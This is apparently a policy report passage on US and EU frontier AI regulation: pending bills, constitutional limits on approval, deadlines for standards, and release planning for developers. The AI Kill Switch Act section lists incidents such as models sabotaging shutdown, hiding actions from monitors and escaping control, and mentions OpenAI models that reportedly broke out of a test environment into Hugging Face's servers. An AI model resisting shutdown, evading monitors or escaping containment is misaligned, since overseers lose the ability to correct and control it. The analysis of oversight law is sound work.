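The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit the use of export controls as a substitute, but officials could still argue that they restricted a model for another reason, such as the risk that foreign spies would use it. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

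The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write most of the rules. Companies would have at least a year before the safety framework and audit became compulsory. They would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the first verifier with room for a client received its licence.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, addresses events after release. It would require companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. The bill covers systems whose training and development used computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of CISA, would have 90 days to write the rules.

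The Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, escaping control, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill does not specify how strong the evidence must be. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day.

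The bill does not provide for review before release, and it might not have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the escape began in a test, while officials could reply that the test ended once the models left the test environment. OpenAI would have a simpler defence for the one model that was unreleased, because the bill covers only technology that a company makes available to others.

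### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

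Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers pay their verifiers, but it requires verifiers to hold a government licence. Under Anthropic's draft, a federal judge would decide whether to halt a model, according to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026).

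Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. The second claim depends on whether officials would keep their other powers. In June Lutnick restricted two models with only a letter, whereas under the draft the government would first have to persuade a judge. If officials could still use export controls for the same purpose, going to court would be an additional option and this claim would be much less convincing.

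The October draft also seems narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June, although a company spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented that framework. According to Quartz (2026), the framework asked for legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments and named four risks, including AI that speeds up AI development. The draft omits that last risk from its grounds for blocking a model. Anthropic promised to revise part of the draft after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

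OpenAI has proposed something in between, in which CAISI would have to test a model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that such a requirement works only as well as CAISI can keep up with new models. This is a serious weakness because CAISI has had so little money.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

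Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most restrictive bill on 23 September. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules and would pause development of advanced AI until the rules were written. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get the department's final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government has to justify stopping a model.

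Some systems could never get approval under the US bill. It would ban superintelligence, which the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or automate AI research. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

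*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the ban would cover models already in use. In their own press release, the sponsors described current models as able to automate AI research and to get round restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are traits listed in the bill. The objection is correct on the text the article quotes, which bars developers from even possessing a system with one of the traits. Supporters might answer that the bill is meant to stop current development, but that is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that it would not pause all AI systems. A test with a measured threshold for each trait would at least let a developer find out whether its model was legal.

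An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing compulsory without creating a new department. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody could deploy such a model without complying with the programme. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

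| Bill | Before release | Who evaluates | Who can stop a model, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published report; no approval | Private verifiers with a government licence | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No review | Nobody in advance | Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident |
| Anthropic's draft | No approval | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, for an imminent risk from one of three sources |
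| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Compliance with a testing programme | Energy Department | The law bars deployment if the developer does not comply |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Approval | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department, by refusing approval; some systems banned outright |

### Whether the Constitution allows approval

The president, acting alone, could not easily create a licensing system for AI. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to authorise it, mainly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of vast economic or political importance. Deciding which of the most powerful AI models may be sold would very probably qualify. An emergency statute might support a short restriction in a real crisis, but that is different from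 requiring every new model to wait for approval.

Even with a statute, a developer could argue that requiring approval violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher think an approval requirement would probably survive such a challenge. They think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use it to write, but not its weights. They would also treat the requirement as an administrative prior restraint, which courts can accept if the procedure is fair, rather than a direct ban on publishing particular information, which the government can rarely justify.

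The main counterargument comes from *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. A federal district court in California held that source code is speech, and an appeals panel later agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. A developer can argue that a model is speech for the same reason, and that officials therefore may not require permission to publish it.

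The decision binds no court, because the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case and the government loosened its rules before a rehearing took place. Also, nobody can read a billion weights the way programmers read source code to learn how a program works. The argument is therefore stronger for a researcher who publishes weights for others to study than for a company that sells answers from a closed model.

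The procedure would matter a great deal, because in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, and to go to court and prove their case if they wanted to keep a film off the screen. Anthropic's draft comes closer to this than the FRONTIER Act does, because it puts the decision before a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could stay off the market for weeks before ordinary court review. *Freedman* concerned films, however, and a judge might accept that delay for a model that could help kill thousands of people.

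Whether a US review was constitutional would also depend on what it tested. A benchmark for hacking ability does not involve opinions, but a review like China's, which checks whether answers respect official values, would almost certainly be unconstitutional. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release, though it offers no evidence that this has happened. Published criteria would make such a demand much easier to detect and challenge.

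### Prospects after the November elections

None of these bills has become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The change helps Trahan, Lieu and Casar, who will be in the House majority. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and thinks it might attract Republicans. The FRONTIER Act already has Republican sponsors, but it would override state laws on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected to its limits on state laws, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). Democrats will have more power to narrow those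 limits in a new version.

Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. He has resisted calls for more oversight, so a bill that made approval routine has little chance before 2029, though a narrower one has better odds. Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill about catastrophic risks, which the publication considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address biological and nuclear threats, but he did not list hacking, the danger that prompted the June order.

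## What a deadline for a standard binds, and whether such deadlines are kept

The bills in Congress would set deadlines for officials to write the rules, such as 180 days for most rules under the FRONTIER Act and 90 days under the AI Kill Switch Act. The June order gave officials 60 days for the framework. These deadlines apply to the government. Developers may also have deadlines, but those come from other provisions and usually fall later.

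### Three kinds of date

A standard can have a due date, by which an authority must produce it, and a start date, when it begins to apply. It can also have a model date, by which a developer must do something about a particular model, such as file a report, so this date depends on the developer's own plans.

The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have all three kinds of date. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the due date for the Code of Practice was 2 May 2025. The start date for the duties that the code explains was 2 August 2025. The model date, by which a developer must notify the Commission, is two weeks after the developer learns that its model will pass the compute threshold.

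The June order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA a 60-day deadline, which ended on 1 August 2026, but set no date from which models had to meet a standard. Companies did not have to submit covered models for review before or after the deadline. The White House did not disclose when companies would begin using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The order's other period, the 30 days before a release to partners, only limits how long the government may have a model that a developer chooses to share.

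The due date also had little effect on when developers came under pressure. The White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in late June, five weeks before the framework was due.

### A deadline that officials can meet in secret

The government says officials finished the framework a day before the deadline. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed the open questions three days before the due date: how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The finished document answered those questions for, at most, the companies that officials briefed. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that people at the 4 August meeting were still discussing whether they needed another one to settle the details, and that the White House had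 not put any single department or official in charge of dealing with the industry.

Stanford researchers had a similar problem when they tracked Biden's 2023 order. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* lists 150 requirements in that order and assesses from public evidence whether agencies carried them out. It marked a requirement "not verifiably implemented" if the only conclusive evidence was a White House fact sheet. The framework would have received that label in August, when the only evidence was one official's statement. The October list of withheld records is better evidence that a text existed, because it includes an entry for a framework dated 31 July. But the government wrote that list too, and outsiders still cannot check whether the text meets the requirements of the order that called for it.

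The classified benchmark was due on the same day, but no official appears to have said publicly that it was ready. The August statement concerned the framework. Officials began clearing partners for "covered" models on 25 June, five weeks before the threshold was due. Either the NSA set the threshold early or officials were using the term before it had a definition.

### Who can enforce a missed deadline

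The president can extend the June order's deadlines or enforce them by pressing or dismissing the officials responsible. Congress can hold hearings and ask questions. Five Democratic senators reportedly wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask for its evaluation criteria, but the White House does not have to answer such a letter.

A developer or a member of the public can do less. Under section 5(c), published in the Federal Register, the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States or its officials. Such clauses are common, and courts would probably reach the same result without one. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, explains that creating a right to sue is the legislature's job. Courts have therefore held that an order resting on the president's own powers cannot create one.

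Deadlines in statutes are stronger, but the U.S. Supreme Court limited their enforcement in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). An environmental group had sued the Bureau of Land Management for failing to protect wild land in Utah from off-road vehicles. A statute required the bureau to keep the land suitable for preservation as wilderness but let it decide how. The Court ruled unanimously that judges can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. The duty to keep the land suitable was too general, because a court enforcing it would end up supervising how the bureau did its work.

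The opinion contrasts this with a provision of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write rules on connecting telephone networks. If the commission had missed that deadline, a court could have ordered it to issue the rules promptly, but could not have told it what to put in them.

Some tasks in the June order would fail the *Norton* test even if Congress had written them into a statute. For example, an instruction to "prioritize the cyber defense" of a network has no clear end point. Designing a framework is a more discrete task, but an executive order that disclaims enforceable rights is a weak basis for arguing that the law requires it. Even a plaintiff who overcame both obstacles would win only a court order to finish the framework. The judge could not tell officials how to define "state-of-the-art", or make them publish the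 text, since the executive order does not mention publication.

A court may still be able to review what an agency produces under an executive order. Sirkovich's *Judicial Review of Agency Noncompliance with Presidential Administrative Orders* discusses a 2023 Biden order on regulatory review that gave nobody a right to enforce it, but a statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, still lets courts set aside arbitrary regulations on the same subjects. If the administration turned the framework into a binding rule, a developer could probably challenge the rule, though not for being late.

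The Freedom of Information Act sets enforceable deadlines. An agency has ten days to decide whether to speed up a request and normally 20 working days to answer it, and the requester can sue if the agency is late. Protect Democracy relied on the ten-day limit when it sued on 1 September, three days before the 20 working days ran out for three of the four agencies. Its brief cites cases in which judges ordered agencies to act by a set date, including one about records needed before an impeachment trial ended. But when the government answered on 30 October, it withheld every page. Protect Democracy had a right to a timely decision, but whether it also has a right to the framework depends on the Act's exemptions.

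The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline would work much like the telephone example. If the Commerce Department missed it, a developer harmed by the delay could probably ask a court to set a new deadline, but the judge could not choose the criteria for licensing verifiers.

### Seven deadlines and what happened to them

The table covers Biden's 2023 order, the June order and the EU's AI Act. "High-risk AI" is the EU's term for systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants.

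| Task | Due | Delivered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order: 13 requirements on managing AI and hiring AI staff | By the end of March 2024 | Fully implemented when auditors reported in September 2024 | Auditors expected agencies to gain AI expertise faster |
| 2023 order: three NIST documents on generative AI, secure software and global standards | 26 July 2024 | 26 July 2024 | Final voluntary guidance on the due date |
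| 2023 order: NIST guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models | 26 July 2024 | First draft on 26 July 2024, second on 15 January 2025; apparently no final version | No finished guide before Trump revoked the order |
| June order: vulnerability clearinghouse | 2 July 2026 | Announced on 14 July 2026 | No public sanction or change of plan |
| June order: voluntary framework | 1 August 2026 | Dated 31 July 2026; unpublished | Companies without a briefing do not know the terms |
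| AI Act: Code of Practice | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | Developers had 23 days with the final code before their duties began, instead of 92 |
| AI Act: harmonised standards for high-risk AI | April 2025, then August 2025 | First standard in October 2026; the rest unfinished | The EU postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |

GAO, Congress's audit office, conducted the audit in the first row by examining agencies' documents and interviewing officials. It found that agencies had fully met all 13 requirements, according to Government Executive (2024). These were mostly administrative tasks within the government's control.

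NIST issued three final documents on day 270, the last day allowed (Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources*, 2024). It released the misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1, that day only as a first draft. This was the closest of the four to a pre-release standard, because it advised developers on managing the dangers of their most capable models. The second draft came out five days before Trump revoked the order that had set the deadline. NIST continued the work after the revocation, keeping the comment period open until 15 March 2025.

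The clearinghouse may have been less late than the table suggests. The June order required the Treasury to "form" it within 30 days and did not mention an announcement. The clearinghouse was already operating when the White House (2026) announced it, so it might have started before 2 July or a few days after.

In the seven cases, agencies met deadlines for general guidance and for tasks they could finish alone, while technical standards that needed agreement among many outside parties came late or remained drafts. This pattern may plausibly hold more generally, but seven cases from three legal texts cannot establish that. The tally also depends on how requirements are grouped, since the first row alone covers 13 of them. The table leaves out about 130 other requirements in the 2023 order. Governments also announce finished work more readily than missed deadlines, so the public record probably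 overstates how often they finish on time.

### The EU postponements

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one has a "presumption of conformity": officials treat it as complying with the matching duties unless they can show otherwise. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, which they also missed.

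The duties were due to start whether or not the standards were ready. In July 2026 the EU changed the dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| High-risk systems | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

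The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, and states that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have begun. Until that month, careful companies had to prepare for the old date even though the EU was about to abandon it, and companies that had not prepared lost little.

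The 16-month delay will also enlarge the group of products that may never have to comply. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can generally keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting them. For example, a hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could stay on the market for years, as long as its maker does not significantly change the design.

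Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo mainly objects that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not change. This goes slightly too far, because the regulation that postponed the dates also narrows one route by which a product's software becomes high-risk. But there is a real risk of another delay, since only one of the standards was out by October 2026, 14 months before the first new start date. The regulation says the Commission should have the remaining guidance and standards ready in time, which was roughly the assumption behind the original timetable.

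The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, even though no harmonised standard exists for them either. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested one as of October 2026, so there is no deadline for one. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Whether deadlines should be short

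Models change much faster than standards bodies work. OpenAI's GPT-4 was two months old when the Commission requested its standards in May 2023, and the first standard appeared 41 months later, after developers had released several more generations of models. Even the June order's 60-day deadline was too long to cover Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which both came out before the framework was ready. A short deadline also forces officials to produce something that others can test and criticise, if they publish it.

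Good standards need outside advice, which takes time. NIST took comments on the first draft of its misuse guidance for 45 days and on the second for 59. The two rounds totaled 104 days, not counting the months of writing between them, while the June order allowed 60 days for everything. The comments seem to have been useful. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) reports that the second draft drew on feedback from more than 70 experts. Officials working on the framework had time to consult a few large developers at most, and the framework reportedly left its main terms undefined.

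The short deadline does not explain why officials kept the framework secret, however. They could have published it in August and taken comments afterwards, but four months later they still had not published it. The deadline is a more plausible reason for the vague terms, though officials have had the same four months to clarify them.

A public draft is probably the best thing to demand on a short deadline. Developers could read and use NIST's draft misuse guidance on the day it was due. The weakness is that an agency may never finish its draft, and NIST apparently has not finished that one. A law could reduce this problem by setting one date for the draft and a later one for the final text, and under *Norton* a court could enforce both.

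### Whether duties should wait for standards

If duties wait for standards, whoever writes the standards can delay the law by working slowly. Companies take part in standards bodies, and some of them would benefit from a delay. There is no good evidence that anyone slowed the European standards on purpose, but a legislature can remove the incentive by fixing the start date in advance. The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the later dates as a backstop. The final regulation uses fixed dates, which are also easier to plan around.

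Some duties also work without an official standard. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its own thresholds and follow them, so it can know what it has promised without a state test. The EU's safety duties for general-purpose models began 23 days after the code of practice was published, and most of the leading developers signed the code.

The objection is that companies cannot tell whether they comply. They may spend money on one interpretation and then have to start again when the standard appears, and officials in different countries may interpret the same words differently. A frontier developer can handle this uncertainty more easily than most companies because it has safety researchers and lawyers and deals with a single AI Office. High-risk AI involves many smaller companies and 27 national supervisory systems.

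The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them began only a year later. This gave the developers some protection. They had to start the work, but they and the Commission had time to find out what the duties meant in practice. The same arrangement would have helped makers of high-risk systems less, because some of them need a certificate from an outside assessor before they can sell a product, and a year without fines does little for a company that cannot find an assessor.

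## How developers can plan while standards are pending

A developer preparing a launch for early 2027 has to plan for published laws, a federal review whose terms it may never have seen, and bills that will probably change before a vote. These justify different amounts of work. For each task, the developer can ask whether the work would still be worth doing if the final standard differed from what it expected.

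### Duties, voluntary procedures and proposals

| What the developer knows | Examples | What it justifies now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in force, or enacted with a fixed start date | California's SB 53; the EU's duties for general-purpose models; New York's RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 | Full compliance, with evidence kept on file |
| Procedures that are voluntary or secret | The framework; CAISI's agreements; the British institute's tests | Contact with officials, tests of hacking ability, spare time in the launch calendar |
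| Proposals | The FRONTIER Act; California's November recommendations; NIST's drafts | Comments on the drafts, and no spending that only the proposal would require |

JD Supra's *California SB 53* suggests that a developer form a working group of lawyers, researchers and security staff, compare its development process with the statute, and keep its safety framework under version control. Version control matters because a company must follow its published framework. If the attorney general sued in 2028 over a 2027 release, the company would need to prove which version applied on the release date. A developer that redacts a published document must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

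Export controls are harder to classify. They are already law, but a developer can't comply with a letter it hasn't received. It can only prepare to comply quickly if one arrives.

Legal advice on the voluntary review quickly became outdated. On 8 June, Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, warned clients of the law firm Jenner & Block that a developer that declined testing could face criticism if its model later harmed national security. Four days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. By the end of the month, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) warned that the threat of sudden export controls made it risky not to take part. Both descriptions of the order are accurate, since participation is still legally optional, but a company that got legal advice in the first week of June should have it updated.

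Proposals justify much less spending. Developers don't yet need to hire a licensed verifier for a bill that would give them at least a year to do so. Sending NIST comments on its uplift draft by 22 February costs little, and developers may have to work with the final version.

### Contact with officials and terms for handing over a model

OpenAI showed officials its plans and what the models could do before it announced GPT-5.6, but it still had to change the launch. Altman wrote that day that the company had been planning open access, according to the Center for American Progress. Early contact does not secure a launch date, though it may reveal an objection while the developer can still address it.

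Since no single department deals with the industry, a developer may have to approach several and keep a record of what each tells it. CAISI is a sensible place to start. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected it to play a meaningful part in the reviews because much of the government's technical expertise is there. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to obtain or maintain security clearances for the staff who will deal with the classified tests. Clearances can take months, and officials may be unable to tell staff without them why they consider a model dangerous.

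Cooper and colleagues tell developers to insist, before they hand anything over, on assurance that the government will protect their information legally and technically. A written agreement could specify where officials will store the model, when they will delete it and who may use it. It should also cover whether the developer's engineers keep access during the review, whether officials will share their findings, and which later changes to the model would require another review. Officials may refuse some of these terms, but it is useful for developers to know that before they hand over the model.

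### Test records that serve several authorities

Testing is expensive, and several authorities want to know about the same dangers. A developer can save work by keeping one full record of each test, with the exact version of the model, the date, the tools, the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were on, and the raw results. A developer with a record of ten simulated attacks on a company network could use it to write a paragraph for its California transparency report and a detailed account for the European AI Office, and could give the complete logs to CAISI. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House moves toward voluntary AI model review framework* (2026) recommends documents that would also satisfy customers, investors and the company's own board.

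The file should also include old attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes regression testing, in which the company checked the new model against jailbreaks that testers had found earlier. A developer that does this can immediately tell an official whether an earlier jailbreak still works.

The developer should keep anything it learns from a classified review separate from its main record. If staff copied such feedback into that record, the company might no longer be able to show it to officials in Brussels or London. The framework may also limit sharing models with other governments, a question Conner left open. Results the company produced itself, before any federal review began, are the safest to reuse.

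### Staged release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now give vetted defenders access that ordinary customers do not have. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the off-the-shelf products businesses can buy are deliberately less capable than developers know their models to be. Early-access groups need not be small. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries on the day Trump signed the June order.

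A staged release gives defenders time to repair their systems, and flaws first appear among customers whom the developer knows by name. It works best if the company decides beforehand what must be true before each new group gets access, so that the sales and safety teams don't have to argue about it on launch day. For example, the company might require seven days without an unrepaired universal jailbreak before it expands access from partners to paying customers.

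The cost is lost revenue, and perhaps some customers' privacy, because the government may want to see the list of partners.

### A plan for sudden withdrawal

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that the government can suspend a developer's flagship product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen. Anthropic had 90 minutes' warning on a Friday evening. A withdrawal plan should therefore name the people who can switch a model off at any hour, the older model that will replace it, and the person who will write to customers. The company should also rehearse the plan, since an untested switchover may not work.

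A developer loses less if it can cut off some users and keep serving the rest. Anthropic could not do this in June, and HSF Kramer reports that the company then changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. That data helps only if the company has it before a letter arrives, and many users will dislike handing it over. Verifying organisations and making them responsible for their own staff might be less intrusive, and would resemble the list of approved organisations that Lutnick accepted for Mythos 5.

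Developers can also build a stricter version of their safeguards in advance. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that Fable 5 came back after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its filters, look for security risks proactively and work with officials on protocols. A company that had already tested a stricter setting could offer to turn it on within the hour. Customers would keep access to the model, though it would be more frustrating to use for a while.

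HSF Kramer suggests that cooperating may restore access to a model sooner than suing. Anthropic did not sue, and the controls on both models were lifted in 18 days. Its customer Legion sued but dropped the case once it regained access, so the court never ruled on the directive. One episode is not enough to show which approach is faster. A developer can also negotiate while its lawyers prepare a claim.

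The customer contract should match the plan. It can let the developer suspend a model on a government's order and, in return, promise the customer prompt notice, an older model as a substitute, and a credit for lost service. A customer paying $30,000 for a 30-day month would receive an $18,000 credit for an 18-day suspension. A suspension clause without a credit leaves the customer with all the risk, and large customers will probably refuse it.

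### A release calendar for 1 March 2027

Suppose a developer wants to release a closed model to the public on Monday 1 March 2027, after 21 days with trusted partners. The partners must receive it on 8 February. The federal review comes before the partner phase, so a full 30-day review has to begin by 9 January. The last column gives the dates if officials take 12 days longer than planned.

| Step | Review ends on time | Review overruns by 12 days |
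|---|---|---|
| Government receives the model | 9 January | 9 January |
| Review ends and partners receive the model | 8 February | 20 February |
| Public release | 1 March | 13 March |

The developer could keep the 1 March date after an overrun by cutting the partner phase from 21 days to nine, but partners would have less than half the planned time to repair their systems. It could instead plan for the overrun and hand the model over on 28 December. Or it could release to partners on 8 February despite the overrun, because the June order allows for no more than 30 days of government access. No published rule forbids that, though a developer that launches while officials are still worried risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

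The twelve-day figure is hypothetical, but it is close to the 13 days between OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 and its public launch. Nobody has published how long reviews have taken since.

Some work has to start well before January. Officials want models that are close to launch-ready, so this developer needs a nearly final one by 9 January, 51 days before the public can use it. That day is a Saturday, so in practice the model is due on Friday the 8th. If the developer expects to need four weeks to agree on how officials will handle the model, it must begin those talks by 12 December.

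The documents that state law requires on deployment would be due when the partners get the model, so their due date shifts with the review, but the deadline for New York's disclosure statement does not. The sales team should promise customers a model "in spring" and keep 1 March as an internal target.

### Whether submitting the model is worth the delay

Review delays a model's release, but it may reduce the chance that the government later forces the model off the market. A developer can estimate whether the delay is worthwhile. If review adds *d* days and lowers the chance of a forced withdrawal from *p* to *q*, it is worthwhile when a withdrawal would lose the developer more than *d* / (*p* − *q*) days of sales.

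As a hypothetical example, suppose review adds 30 days and cuts the chance of withdrawal from 10% to 2%. For that reduction alone to justify the review, a withdrawal would have to cause more than 30 / 0.08 = 375 days of delay. If review runs alongside the developer's own final tests and adds just three days, the threshold falls to 3 / 0.08 = 37.5 days.

| Days added by review | Break-even cost if the chance falls from 10% to 2% | Break-even cost if it falls from 10% to 8% |
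|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.5 days of delay | 150 days |
| 13 | 162.5 days | 650 days |
| 30 | 375 days | 1,500 days |

In the earlier example, a model earns $10 million a day and an 18-day withdrawal costs $500 million, the same as 50 days of delay. With the larger fall in risk, that developer breaks even if review adds four days, so review is worthwhile if it adds three days but not if it adds 30.

The amount of overlap with the developer's own testing therefore matters a great deal. Some overlap is realistic. When OpenAI began the preview of GPT-5.6, it was planning two more weeks of human testing before the wider launch, according to Fortune (2026). But if the reported limit on "employees" applies to the developer's own engineers, the delay would move back towards 30 days. A developer should find out whether the limit covers its engineers before it agrees to anything else.

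The least certain number in the calculation is how much government review lowers the risk of a forced withdrawal. Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model and was still forced to withdraw it, so review does not guarantee protection. Review could also raise the risk by drawing officials' attention to an ability they would otherwise have missed. But the head of BIS has implied that staying out of review is risky too. There has been only one forced withdrawal, which is far too few to estimate a probability. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumption the decision depends on than for producing an answer.

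It also leaves out most of the reasons for having a review. If officials find a flaw that would have helped criminals attack hospitals, the hospitals get most of the benefit and none of it appears in the developer's accounts. Review can also benefit the developer and its partners by giving them an early-access phase that the government supports. Levi and colleagues expect that companies that decline may be at a disadvantage in winning federal contracts and getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

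Some of the factors left out of the calculation weigh against submission. A reviewer might leak the model, and Davis Wright Tremaine raised the possibility that officials would use the review period to extract concessions. A company that considers its model dangerous should give great weight to the safety of others, and may reasonably submit the model even when the calculation favors not doing so.

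### A large developer of closed models

A company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google should plan on a review for any model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor. These companies have the most revenue at stake, their models are the most likely to be covered, and they can afford staff with security clearances and a second testing team. Their main task is to limit the delay from the review by running their own tests at the same time. They should also keep the launch date private until officials have finished.

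Smaller updates need a different policy, because a company that offered officials every version for 30 days would rarely release anything. The company could instead give officials its own scores for the model's hacking ability before and after each update, and propose a full review only when the difference is large.

### A small developer that officials have not briefed

A small developer first needs to know whether its model is near the threshold, which it can judge by comparing the model with released frontier models on public hacking benchmarks. If the model is clearly behind, the chance of a forced withdrawal is probably tiny, and review is not worth the delay. A 30-day review that cut that chance from 1% to zero would be worthwhile only if a withdrawal were at least as bad for the developer as a 3,000-day delay.

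A small company whose model is unusually good at hacking has more at stake, because a forced withdrawal might end the business. That risk could justify even the full delay, although a start-up with six months of cash would spend a sixth of it waiting. The June order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered. The company should ask in writing and request the terms of the framework at the same time, so that it has a record if nobody replies.

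Customers may care about federal review before the law requires it. TechTarget quotes Lisa Falzone of the security company Athena Security, who thinks passing a federal review could become a "meaningful trust signal" for buyers. A small developer that cannot get a federal review could offer its test records or a report from an independent tester instead.

### An open-weight developer

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports a planned exemption from vetting. The exemption may not last, so a developer planning to launch in mid-2027 should leave time in its schedule for a review, even though one may not happen.

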